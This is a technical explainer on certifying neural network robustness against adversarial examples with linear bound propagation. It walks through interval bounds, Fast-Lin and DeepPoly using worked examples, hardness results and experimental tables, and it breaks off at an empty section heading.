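# DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and backward linear bound propagation for certifying the robustness of neural networks

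## What it means to certify a classifier, and how linear bounds do it

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, carefully chosen changes to the input can make it predict a wrong class with high confidence. These changed inputs are called adversarial examples. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that there are none near a given input. Fast-Lin and CROWN, both from 2018, and DeepPoly, from 2019, are one family of certifiers. They enclose each nonlinear unit of the network between a lower and an upper line, then substitute those lines backward from the output to the input to get a guaranteed limit on how much the scores can change.

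Each layer of these networks computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. Most of the theory concerns one such function, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Robustness, margin and radius

We can only prove a property of a network if we can state it formally. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that we cannot write a formula for "this picture shows a dog", and that if we could, we would probably not need the network. Robustness is easier to state because it refers only to the network's own outputs. For an input x0 and a distance ε, the ℓp ball around x0 contains every input x with ‖x − x0‖p ≤ ε. For p = ∞, each pixel may change by up to ε; for p = 2, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change,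 and for p = 1, to the sum of the absolute changes. The network is locally robust at x0 if it gives the same class to every input in the ball. The class need not be correct, so a network that classifies a dog as a cat across the whole ball is still locally robust at x0.

There are too many inputs to check one at a time. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), who introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. Even if each pixel could take only two values, the ball would contain 2^784 images.

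Certifiers therefore treat the question as a minimization problem. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, and the network is robust on the ball exactly when the margin for every rival is positive throughout the ball. With ten classes, there are nine margins to check. A positive lower bound on each margin's minimum is enough to prove robustness, so the certifier doesn't have to compute the minimum exactly.

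The true radius is the distance from x0 to the nearest adversarial example, and so the limit on how large ε can grow before robustness fails. One kind of program bounds it from above and another bounds it from below. An attack gives an upper bound by searching the ball for an adversarial example, usually by following gradients. If it finds one at some distance, the true radius is at most that distance. If it finds none, there may still be one in the ball. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A strong attack, with 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points, failed to change the class of an image of an eight at ε = 0.1, but exhaustive search found an image within the same distance that the network classified as a two.

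The certified radius is the largest ε at which the certifier succeeds. It is found by binary search and is a lower bound on the true radius. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), who introduced Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, measured the certified radius, the true radius and the distance an attack needed on a toy MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer. They used 100 images, with a randomly chosen rival class for each. In the ℓ∞ norm, the averages were 0.0309 for the certified radius, 0.0777 for the true radius and 0.0806 for the attack distance. The average attack distance was therefore within 4 percent of the average true radius, which was 2.5 times the average certified radius. Only the certificate is a guarantee, though, and on networks too large for an exact solver, the true radius is known only to lie between the certified radius and the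 attack distance.

### Soundness, completeness and the price of exact answers

A certifier is sound if it never certifies a ball containing an input that the network classifies differently from x0. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves that a ball contains no such input or finds one. A program that never certifies anything is sound, so the difficulty is in certifying often while remaining sound. When a sound but incomplete certifier fails, the network may still be robust, with a bound too loose to show it. The arguments below establish soundness in real arithmetic, and floating-point rounding needs separate treatment.

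Complete methods use the fact that a ReLU is either on (output equal to input) or off (output zero). Fixing the mode of every ReLU makes the network a linear function, so a linear program can efficiently decide whether any allowed input with that pattern of modes produces a forbidden output. However, n ReLUs can have up to 2^n patterns. Solvers for mixed-integer programs or logical constraints skip many of them, but their running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

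This is very likely unavoidable. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for thousands of other problems believed to have none. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them. To show that the problem is in NP, the original proof guessed an adversarial input and checked it, but did not show that an input of polynomial length exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on/off pattern and use a linear program to find the input. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether an adversarial input exists, and its complement, deciding that none exists, is co-NP-complete.

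The problem remains hard even for shallow or narrow networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide, whose depth may grow. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, and if that number is bounded, the problem takes polynomial time.

Approximating the ℓ1 radius is also hard in the worst case. Weng and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of neurons. A fast certifier may still do well on the networks people actually train, but this has to be shown by experiment.

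Incomplete certifiers are faster than complete ones but give looser bounds. Modern complete verifiers also rely heavily on incomplete certifiers, which they use to bound each case after splitting a hard problem into cases, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation is the sound method that needs the least computation. It passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron forward through the network. If the values entering a layer with weights W and constants b have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the values leaving it have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying a ReLU to both ends of each interval then gives the new bounds, because the function never decreases. Gowal and colleagues estimate that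 the whole method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

Singh and colleagues use a network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], so the input region is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. Its outputs x11 and x12 are the scores of class 1 and class 2. The interval ranges below follow from the rules just given, and the exact ranges come from direct calculation.

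| Variable | Definition | Interval range | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | ReLU(x3) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | ReLU(x4) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | ReLU(x7) | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | ReLU(x8) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
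| x12 | x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| margin | x11 − x12 | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

The lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2 = −1, so the proof fails even though the network is robust on the whole square. The term x10 cancels in the difference x11 − x12, leaving x9 + 1. Since x7 is a sum of two non-negative numbers, x9 equals x7, and the margin is ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1. The sum of the two ReLUs ranges from 0 to 2, so the true margin is between 1 and 3.

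The value −1 would require x11 to be at its minimum, where x10 = 0, and x12 to be at its maximum, where x10 = 2, so no input can produce it. The intervals for x11 and x12 don't record that both outputs depend on x10, so the subtraction has to allow for every combination. The same loss occurs earlier, at x7. There, x7 = 4 would require both x5 = 2, which happens only at x1 = x2 = 1, and x6 = 2, which happens only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1.

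Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the margin before computing any bound. In this example, the expression to bound becomes x9 + 1, and intervals give [1, 5], which completes the proof. But merging removes only the overestimate from the last layer. The one at x7 remains, and in a deep network such overestimates accumulate from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues addressed this by training the network to have tight interval bounds. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, they cut the share of test images without a proof of correct classification from the previous best of 19.32 percent to 8.05 percent, using an exact solver with a time limit for the final check. Interval bounds are often too loose to prove anything about a network trained without certification in mind.

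### Lines in place of intervals

The x10 terms cancelled because the margin was still a formula when they were combined. Linear bound propagation extends this to every layer. It keeps the margin as a linear expression in the neurons of one layer, rewrites it in terms of the previous layer, and computes a number only at the input. The expression stays linear when weighted sums are substituted into it, but generally not when ReLUs are.

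Some ReLUs can be replaced exactly by linear functions. Let l and u be pre-activation bounds for a neuron, so that its ReLU's input z satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u for all allowed network inputs. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and can be replaced by z; if u ≤ 0, it is always off and can be replaced by zero. Neurons of both kinds are called stable. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and no single line matches its ReLU over the whole range. In the small network, the ReLU fed by x7, whose range is [0, 4], is stable, while those fed by x3, x4 and x8 are unstable.

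Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, encloses the output y of an unstable ReLU by three linear inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third line joins (l, 0) to (u, u) and lies above the ReLU's graph between those points because the graph bends upward. The three lines bound a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains this part of the graph. For x5 in the example, with l = −2 and u = 2, the inequalities are x5 ≥ 0, x5 ≥ x3 and x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1.

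A linear program can handle all the triangles of a network at once, but it is slow for large networks. Substitution is faster, but Singh and colleagues show that the number of bounds can grow exponentially. For example, if x7 = x5 + x6, where x5 has two lower bounds (0 and x3) and x6 has two (0 and x4), then x7 has four: 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. In general, an expression with positive coefficients on p unstable neurons has 2^p lower bounds. Twenty such neurons give more than a million, and the next layer multiplies the number again. Upper bounds multiply in the same way through the neurons with negative coefficients.

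The certifiers in this family avoid the explosion by keeping a single lower line, y = αz, for each unstable neuron. The lower slope α can be any number between 0 and 1, because αz is then at most 0 where z is negative and at most z where z is positive. This lower line and one upper line make up the neuron's linear relaxation. To bound the margin from below, backward substitution starts at the output and works back to the input, replacing each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is a single linear function a·x + b of the input, however many layers the network has. It is a valid lower bound because no replacement can increase the expression.

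The last step, concretization, turns that function into a number by taking its minimum over the ball. Write x = x0 + δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. Hölder's inequality states that |a·δ| ≤ ‖a‖q ‖δ‖p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, and for every a some δ attains equality. The minimum is therefore exactly

a·x0 + b − ε‖a‖q.

These minima can all be computed without an optimization solver. For ℓ∞ balls, q is 1, and the worst change moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient. For ℓ2 balls, q is 2. For ℓ1 balls, q is ∞, and the worst change applies all of ε to the coordinate whose coefficient is largest in absolute value. With ε = 1 around the origin, the minimum of x1 + x2 is −2 for the ℓ∞ ball, −√2 for the ℓ2 ball and −1 for the ℓ1 ball. If the allowed inputs form a box with separate limits for each coordinate, as when pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the minimum is found by setting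 each coordinate to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative.

The lines for a neuron depend on its pre-activation bounds, l and u, so a certifier must compute these before it can substitute through that neuron. Ehlers starts from interval arithmetic. Weng and colleagues instead run the backward procedure for every neuron, layer by layer from the input, treating each as the output of a smaller network. This extra work can tighten the bounds and so shrink the triangles. A triangle's area is −l·u/2, so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter. Looser triangles in early layers also widen the bounds in later layers, which makes the triangles there larger.

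## Fast-Lin: two parallel lines for each uncertain ReLU

Any lower slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line under an unstable ReLU, so a certifier needs a rule for picking one. In Fast-Lin, Weng and colleagues copy the slope of the upper line. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they set d = u/(u − l) and use

d·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ d·(z − l).

The upper line is the top edge of Ehlers's triangle, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. Between l and u, the two lines enclose a parallelogram of area −l·u, twice the area of the triangle. Fast-Lin therefore trades some precision for speed at every unstable neuron.

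### One recursion for both bounds

Backward substitution replaces an unstable neuron in an expression with one of its two lines, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient w. In Fast-Lin both lines have slope d, so the coefficient passed back to the previous layer is w·d whatever the sign of w. Only the constant differs, being zero for the lower line and −w·d·l for the upper one. Bounding the expression from above instead of from below swaps the lines, which again changes only the constant.

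A single chain of matrix products can therefore carry all the outputs of a layer back to the input. Let W(k) and b(k) be the weights and constants of layer k in a network with m layers. Let D(k) be the diagonal matrix with one entry per neuron of layer k: d if the neuron is unstable, 1 if it is always on, 0 if it is always off. Starting from A(m−1) = W(m)D(m−1), Weng and colleagues compute

A(k−1) = A(k) W(k) D(k−1)

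until they reach A(0), with the identity matrix as D(0). Each row of A(0) holds the input coefficients for one output. Let c be the sum of b(m) and all the products A(k)b(k), and let a be the entry for a given neuron in that output's row of A(k). The output then lies between two linear functions of the input:

- lower: A(0)x + c − Σ a·l, summed over the unstable neurons with a < 0;
- upper: A(0)x + c − Σ a·l, summed over the unstable neurons with a > 0.

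These are parallel planes, and the vertical distance between them is the sum of |a|·|l| over all unstable neurons. Concretization lowers the lower plane and raises the upper one by ε times the q-norm of the row. A neuron whose range barely crosses zero adds little to the distance, because either l or d (a factor of a) is close to zero.

If the slopes were unequal, D would differ between outputs and between the upper and lower bounds, which would then need separate recursions. Weng and colleagues say they chose these parallel lines for computational efficiency, and they don't claim that the lines are the tightest.

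### From the first layer to a certified radius

The matrix D(k) depends on the pre-activation bounds of layer k, which the algorithm computes layer by layer. Concretization gives the exact ranges of the first layer's weighted sums, and these determine D(1). The recursion then uses D(1) to bound the second layer's weighted sums, those bounds determine D(2), and so on. The algorithm saves the matrix products from one layer and reuses them for the next.

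Fast-Lin multiplies matrices by matrices, while an ordinary forward run multiplies a matrix by a vector. With n neurons per layer, each product takes on the order of n³ multiplications instead of n², although Weng and colleagues liken the computation per layer to that of a forward run. This growth is polynomial, unlike the worst case for exact solvers, but wide networks still require a lot of computation.

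At the last layer, the algorithm merges the margin into the weights, as Gowal and colleagues do, by replacing W(m) with a single row, the weights of the predicted class minus those of the rival class. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the current ε passes. The binary search for the certified radius took at most 15 steps in the experiments.

Every ε that passes is certified, in real arithmetic, whatever happened at the other values the search tried. This is worth spelling out because the test can fail at one ε and pass at a larger one. Take a network with one input x, an original input of 0, and the margin

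ReLU(x + 1) − 0.7·ReLU(x + 10) + 6.35.

The smallest value of this margin is 0.05, at x = −1, so the network is robust at every ε. Fast-Lin's lower bound is 0.05 at ε = 1, about −0.017 at ε = 1.5, and 0.05 again at ε = 2.5. Between ε = 1 and ε = 2.5, the slope d for the first neuron falls from 1 to 0.7, at which point it exactly cancels the slope of the second term. A search that tests ε = 1.5 and then moves to smaller values will report a valid radius, but a smaller one than the test could certify.

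### The small network again

In the network of Singh and colleagues, x3 and x4 both range over [−2, 2], so d = 0.5 for both ReLUs in the first layer:

0.5·x3 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1, and 0.5·x4 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1.

Since x3 + x4 = 2·x1, adding the lines puts x7 = x5 + x6 between x1 and x1 + 2, which gives the range [−1, 3]. In the same way, x8 lies between x2 − 1 and x2 + 1, which gives [−2, 2]. The range for x7 crosses zero, so Fast-Lin treats x9 = ReLU(x7) as unstable, with slope 3/4:

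0.75·x7 ≤ x9 ≤ 0.75·x7 + 0.75.

The margin row reduces x11 − x12 to x9 + 1. Substituting back to the input gives

0.75·x1 + 1 ≤ margin ≤ 0.75·x1 + 3.25,

so the margin lies in [0.25, 4] and the proof succeeds. The true range is [1, 3]. Without the margin row, the same lines give x11 ≥ −0.25 and x12 ≤ 2. The difference could then be as low as −2.25, and the proof would fail.

x7 appears unstable only because of the lines. It is a sum of two ReLU outputs, so it can't be negative, but the line 0.5·x3 drops to −1 at x3 = −2, where the ReLU is zero. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2021) states that Fast-Lin's bounds are tighter than interval bounds. This is usually true but not guaranteed. Here interval arithmetic gives x7 the range [0, 4], whose lower end is exact, and with the last layer merged it gives a margin of at least 1.

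Keeping the better end of each range gives [0, 3] for x7, so the neuron is stable and x9 equals x7. Substituting back then gives a margin of at least x1 + 1, whose minimum is 0, and the proof fails. The lines under x5 and x6 give the loose lower bound x7 ≥ x1. The earlier slope of 0.75 scaled that bound down, but the exact slope of 1 leaves it unchanged. So with Fast-Lin's rule for choosing lines, tighter pre-activation bounds can lead to a looser bound on the margin.

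### The same bounds from a linear program

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) derives the same layer bounds by a different argument. It starts from the linear program over all the triangles, which has a variable for every neuron and takes too long to solve for each image and rival class.

They therefore work with the dual, a maximization problem that accompanies every linear program of this kind. Any feasible point of the dual is a set of weights for adding the constraints together into one inequality that bounds the margin from below. This bound is valid even when the point is not optimal, and the best feasible point gives the minimum of the original program.

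Wong and Kolter prove that a backward pass through the network produces such points without a solver. The pass carries the margin's coefficients from layer to layer. At an unstable neuron, it multiplies a negative coefficient by u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line, and a positive coefficient by a freely chosen α between 0 and 1. This α is the slope of the lower bound y ≥ αz, which combines the edge y ≥ z with weight α and the edge y ≥ 0 with weight 1 − α.

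Fast-Lin then fixes α at u/(u − l). Positive and negative coefficients get the same multiplier, so the backward pass becomes linear, and its multipliers are the entries of D. Weng and colleagues note that the two procedures for computing layer bounds coincide, and Boopathy and colleagues also describe the methods as equivalent. DeepZ, another certifier from 2018, is equally precise.

Weng and colleagues chose the slope u/(u − l) to get a fast recursion. Wong and Kolter justify it with a second derivation of the dual, in which u/(u − l) is the largest α that does not add a penalty term to the bound. By their theorem, every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. The α that gives the highest bound depends on the network and the input, so it is not necessarily u/(u − l).

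Given the same pre-activation bounds, Fast-Lin can never give a tighter bound than the linear program over the triangles, because Fast-Lin evaluates one feasible point of that program's dual.

Wong and Kolter find the largest certified ε with Newton's method, in five or six steps, and describe the certificate as monotone in ε. This is true if the certifier solves the linear program exactly at every layer, because a larger ball only enlarges the triangles. With the slope fixed at u/(u − l), monotonicity can fail, as it does for the one-input network above. As before, the only consequence is that the search can miss a larger certifiable radius.

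They also show that interval-style bounds can be very loose on a deeper network. In a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, one output varied only between 1.81 and 1.85 for ε = 0.05. Bounding each layer by independent ranges gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47 for that output, while the relaxed set built from triangles closely matched the true set. The advantage of intervals on the small network of Singh and colleagues is therefore peculiar to that example.

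### What no fast method can guarantee

Fast-Lin does not guarantee how close its certified radius is to the true one. For ℓ1 balls, Weng and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to find the smallest number of sets from a given list that together contain all of n elements. Earlier work had shown that this number is hard to approximate within the same factor. Weng and colleagues build a network with one input per set, all zero at the start, where raising an input to 1 selects its set. The later neurons check whether the selected sets contain every element, and the output becomes positive only if they do. The network counts a set only once its input exceeds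 1 − 1/s, where s is the number of sets, so that an attacker cannot cover the elements by raising many inputs slightly. Selecting r sets moves the input by an ℓ1 distance of r, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example is about the size of the smallest cover. A good estimate of the radius would therefore be a good estimate of that size.

Here n is the number of elements. The network also needs neurons for the sets and for taking maxima and minima, so if n instead counts all the neurons, the factor may be a smaller constant times ln n. Under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, Weng and colleagues also rule out algorithms that run in time 2^o(n^c) for some constant c between 0 and 1.

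Fast-Lin runs in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, there are networks on which its ℓ1 radius is too small by at least about this factor. The proof uses networks built to encode set cover. It doesn't show how far off Fast-Lin is on a particular network trained on images, and it doesn't cover ℓ∞ or ℓ2 balls. It also puts no upper limit on Fast-Lin's error. For example, the one-input network above has no adversarial example at any distance, but Fast-Lin's test fails for every ε above about 2.7.

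### Measured radii and running times

Weng and colleagues tested fully connected networks on MNIST and on CIFAR, a standard set of small colour photographs. They write 2×[20] for a network with two layers of 20 neurons each. Each result is an average over 100 random test images, each with a randomly chosen rival class. They timed every method on one CPU core.

On the smallest networks, Fast-Lin can be compared with Reluplex, the exact solver by Katz and colleagues that supplied the true radii for the toy MNIST network described earlier. On that network, 2×[20], Fast-Lin certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0309, while the true average was 0.0777. A linear program over the triangles reached only 0.0319, even when Weng and colleagues also used linear programs to compute every pre-activation bound. Fast-Lin's simpler lines therefore reduced the certified radius by only 3 percent, and nearly all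 of the shortfall from the true radius comes from relaxing each ReLU separately. On 3×[20], the radii were 0.0229 for Fast-Lin, 0.0246 for the linear programs and 0.0682 for Reluplex. Fast-Lin took about 6 milliseconds per image on that network, and Reluplex took 11.6 hours.

The parallel lines reduce the certified radius more in the ℓ2 norm. On the 2×[20] network, Fast-Lin certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.63, 32 percent smaller than the 0.92 certified by the full set of linear programs.

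Reluplex could not handle the larger networks, so an attack gives the upper limit on their true radius. The linear program in the following table takes its pre-activation bounds from Fast-Lin and is solved only for the output. The third-to-last column is the attack distance divided by Fast-Lin's radius. All radii are for the ℓ∞ norm.

| Network | Fast-Lin | Linear program | Attack | Ratio | Fast-Lin time | Linear program time |
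|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.129 | 4.2 | 156 ms | 20.8 s |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 0.148 | 6.7 | 1.12 s | 52.7 s |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | 0.0082 | too slow | 0.130 | 15.8 | 2.25 s | – |
| CIFAR 5×[2048] | 0.0017 | too slow | 0.0235 | 13.8 | 26.2 s | – |
| CIFAR 6×[2048] | 0.0009 | too slow | 0.0187 | 20.7 | 37.0 s | – |
| CIFAR 7×[1024] | 0.0013 | too slow | 0.0218 | 16.3 | 10.6 s | – |

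Where the linear program ran, it certified a radius about 10 percent larger than Fast-Lin's but took 47 to 133 times as long. The difference in time grows if the certifier has to rule out every rival class, because the linear program must be solved separately for each one, while Fast-Lin bounds all the outputs together. On MNIST 3×[1024], ruling out every rival class took 227 seconds with the linear program and 0.9 seconds with Fast-Lin.

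On MNIST, the gap between Fast-Lin's bound and the attack distance widens with depth, from a factor of 4 to a factor of 16. The attack distance hardly changes between the three networks. CLEVER, which estimates the radius by sampling gradients and gives no guarantee, also stays nearly level, at 0.071, 0.072 and 0.079. Both results suggest that the true radius stays roughly the same and Fast-Lin's bounds get looser as relaxations accumulate, rather than the true radius shrinking while the attack gets worse at finding close examples.

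On CIFAR, the certified radii are very small in absolute terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. All three average radii are less than half of that, so a typical certificate doesn't cover a change of even one step in a single pixel.

For ℓ2 balls, a much simpler method can certify radii similar to Fast-Lin's. It bounds how fast the scores can change by multiplying the operator norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's operator norm is the most that it can stretch a vector. This takes almost no time. On MNIST 4×[1024], the method certified an ℓ2 radius of 0.177, against 0.189 for Fast-Lin. When the rival class was the one that the network scored lowest, the simpler method certified the larger radius, 0.237 against 0.207. Weng and colleagues describe the method's radii as much worse than their own, and for ℓ∞ balls they are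 close to zero.

The same paper introduces Fast-Lip, which uses Fast-Lin's pre-activation bounds to bound the gradient of the margin within the ball, then computes a certified radius from that gradient bound. For ℓ1 balls on MNIST 2×[1024], Fast-Lip certified a radius of 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin, but on the deepest networks its radii were many times smaller than Fast-Lin's.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

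Weng and colleagues also used Fast-Lin to compare two defences on MNIST. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened class probabilities of another network, and adversarial training trains it on attacked images, here with ε = 0.3. For random rivals, the average certified radius on 3×[1024] was 0.022 without a defence, 0.038 with distillation and 0.173 with adversarial training. On 4×[1024], the averages were 0.008, 0.020 and 0.112, respectively. Weng and colleagues call the radii after adversarial training close to the 0.3 used in training, but the averages they report across both networks and all choices of rival range only from 0.096 to 0.201.

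A larger certified radius may mean that the network has become more robust, or only that the bounds have become tighter. Adversarial training did increase the true radius of the three-layer network on average, because the certified average of 0.173 exceeds the 0.148 at which the attack succeeded on the undefended network. On the four-layer network, the certified average of 0.112 is below the corresponding 0.130, so the comparison doesn't show whether the true radius grew. Distillation more than doubled the certified radius on this network, yet Wong and Kolter list it among the defences that later attacks defeated.

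Wong and Kolter also trained networks to minimize a loss computed from the bound. On a convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification fell from 100 percent after ordinary training to 5.82 percent. The stronger of two attacks caused errors on 4.11 percent, so less than 2 percent of the images remained undecided. Ordinary test error rose from 1.07 to 1.80 percent, and training required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as usual. The bounds were tight partly because few neurons in the trained network were unstable, and the relaxation is exact for the rest.

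That tightness is specific to the bound used in training. Boopathy and colleagues trained some networks with interval bounds and others with an approximation of Fast-Lin's bounds that takes less computation. When they certified both kinds with Fast-Lin on 100 random test images, the networks trained with interval bounds did worse.

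## DeepPoly: an abstract domain with a chosen lower line

In the small network, Fast-Lin's sloping lower lines give x7 a lower bound of −1, although its true minimum is 0. A flat line at zero under each ReLU would give a bound of 0. For other neurons, the line y = z is better. DeepPoly picks one of these two lines for each unstable neuron. The upper and lower lines then have different slopes, so each bound needs its own backward substitution. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly as an abstract interpreter, a kind of program already used to prove properties of ordinary software.

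### Running a network on sets of values

An ordinary run of a program computes one value for each variable. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, instead runs the program on descriptions of sets of values. Each description is an abstract element, and the collection of descriptions the analysis may use is its abstract domain. Every operation in the program needs an abstract transformer, a rule that turns a description of the operation's inputs into a description of its outputs. A transformer is sound if the output description covers every output the operation can produce from the inputs covered by the input description.

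To certify a classifier, the analysis starts with a description of the ball around x0 and applies one transformer after another. If every output covered by the final description has a positive margin, the network is robust on the ball. Otherwise the analysis is inconclusive, because the description may include outputs that the network never produces. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) calls designing transformers the hardest part of such an analysis, because they must be sound, fast and precise at once.

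The simplest example is interval bound propagation, whose abstract elements are boxes that give each neuron a range but don't record how neurons depend on each other. At the other extreme, the polyhedron domain allows any number of linear inequalities between neurons. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) shows that this domain can describe a single ReLU by its triangle, which fits inside the shapes that less expressive domains have to use. DeepPoly also uses polyhedra, but avoids exponential growth in the number of inequalities by allowing at most two per neuron.

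### Two lines and two numbers per neuron

Singh and colleagues first write the network as a list of assignments, with separate variables for a neuron's weighted sum and for its ReLU output. The variables x1 to x12 of the small network are such a list. For each variable xi, a DeepPoly element stores

- a lower constraint, xi ≥ Li(x), and an upper constraint, xi ≤ Ui(x), where Li and Ui are linear functions of variables that come earlier in the list;
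- two numbers, li and ui.

A network with n variables therefore has 2n linear constraints, whatever its depth. Since each constraint refers only to earlier variables, repeated substitution always ends at the input.

The element represents the set of all points (x1, …, xn) that satisfy the linear constraints. The numbers li and ui do not restrict this set further, but they must satisfy the invariant that li ≤ xi ≤ ui at every point in the set. The ReLU transformer must determine whether its input can change sign, and this invariant lets it do so by reading the two stored numbers.

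Suppose a ReLU has input z between l < 0 and u > 0, output y and lower line y ≥ λz. DeepPoly stores λ·l as the numeric lower bound for y. For λ = 0 this is 0, but for λ = 1 it is l, which is negative even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The invariant requires this because the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) allow the point z = l, y = l. If the stored bound were 0, this point would satisfy the constraints but lie outside the stored range.

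This would break the soundness of the next step. If y then entered another ReLU, the transformer would treat that ReLU as always on, because the stored lower bound is 0, and set its output equal to y. At y = l, though, the ReLU's output is 0, so the new element would miss a point it has to cover. The final certificate would still be correct, because zero is a true lower bound for every value the network actually computes. A domain that treated the stored numbers as extra constraints could therefore use zero. Singh and colleagues prove soundness for the simpler domain, in which the linear constraints alone define the set.

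### Choosing between slope 0 and slope 1

DeepPoly treats stable neurons exactly and keeps Fast-Lin's upper line for unstable ones. The lower line is y = λz, where λ is either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines.

Limiting the choice to 0 and 1 costs nothing by this measure. The vertical gap between the upper line and λz is −λl at z = l and (1 − λ)u at z = u, so the area between the lines is

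(u − l)·((1 − λ)u − λl)/2.

This expression is linear in λ, so its minimum over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 is at one of the ends. The area is u(u − l)/2 for λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for λ = 1. DeepPoly therefore uses the flat line if u ≤ −l, when at least half of the interval from l to u is negative, and the line y = z otherwise.

Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − l), lies strictly between 0 and 1, so its area is never smaller than DeepPoly's and equals it only if u = −l. With l = −1 and u = 3, the area is 3 for Fast-Lin, 6 for the flat line and 2 for y = z. The full triangle has an area of 1.5, but it needs two lower lines.

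The area measures how well two lines fit one neuron, not how later layers use that neuron. The rule is therefore a heuristic, and a smaller area need not give a better bound on the margin. *ERAN*, the tool from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab that includes DeepPoly, applies the rule by default but has an option to turn it off. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies the two alternatives that each use one fixed lower line for every unstable neuron, under the names DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1.

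### Max-pooling

Many image classifiers also contain max-pooling, an operation that outputs the largest value in a small group of neurons. If the lower number of one neuron in the group exceeds the upper numbers of all the others, that neuron is always the largest, and DeepPoly sets the output equal to it. Otherwise, DeepPoly picks the neuron xk with the largest lower number and uses

xk ≤ y ≤ the largest upper number in the group.

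For example, let y be the maximum of p, which ranges over [0, 3], and q, which ranges over [1, 2]. Neither input is always larger, so DeepPoly records q ≤ y ≤ 3. The lower constraint is sound because a maximum is at least as large as each of its inputs. The upper constraint is a constant, so it doesn't record how y depends on p and q, and substituting it for y later can't cancel any terms in p or q.

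*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) calls this upper bound loose. The MaxLin certifier, from *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), replaces the constant with a sloping line that depends on the neuron with the largest upper number. In the example, MaxLin's line is y ≤ 2 + p/3, which equals DeepPoly's limit of 3 when p = 3 and falls to 2 when p = 0.

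Developers can make such changes without modifying the rest of the analysis, because each operation has its own transformer. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes a framework in which a language model proposes a DeepPoly transformer for a new activation function, and an automatic checker either proves the transformer sound or returns a counterexample.

DeepPoly also has transformers for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped activation functions. It encloses each function between two lines in the same way.

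### Backward substitution and its proof

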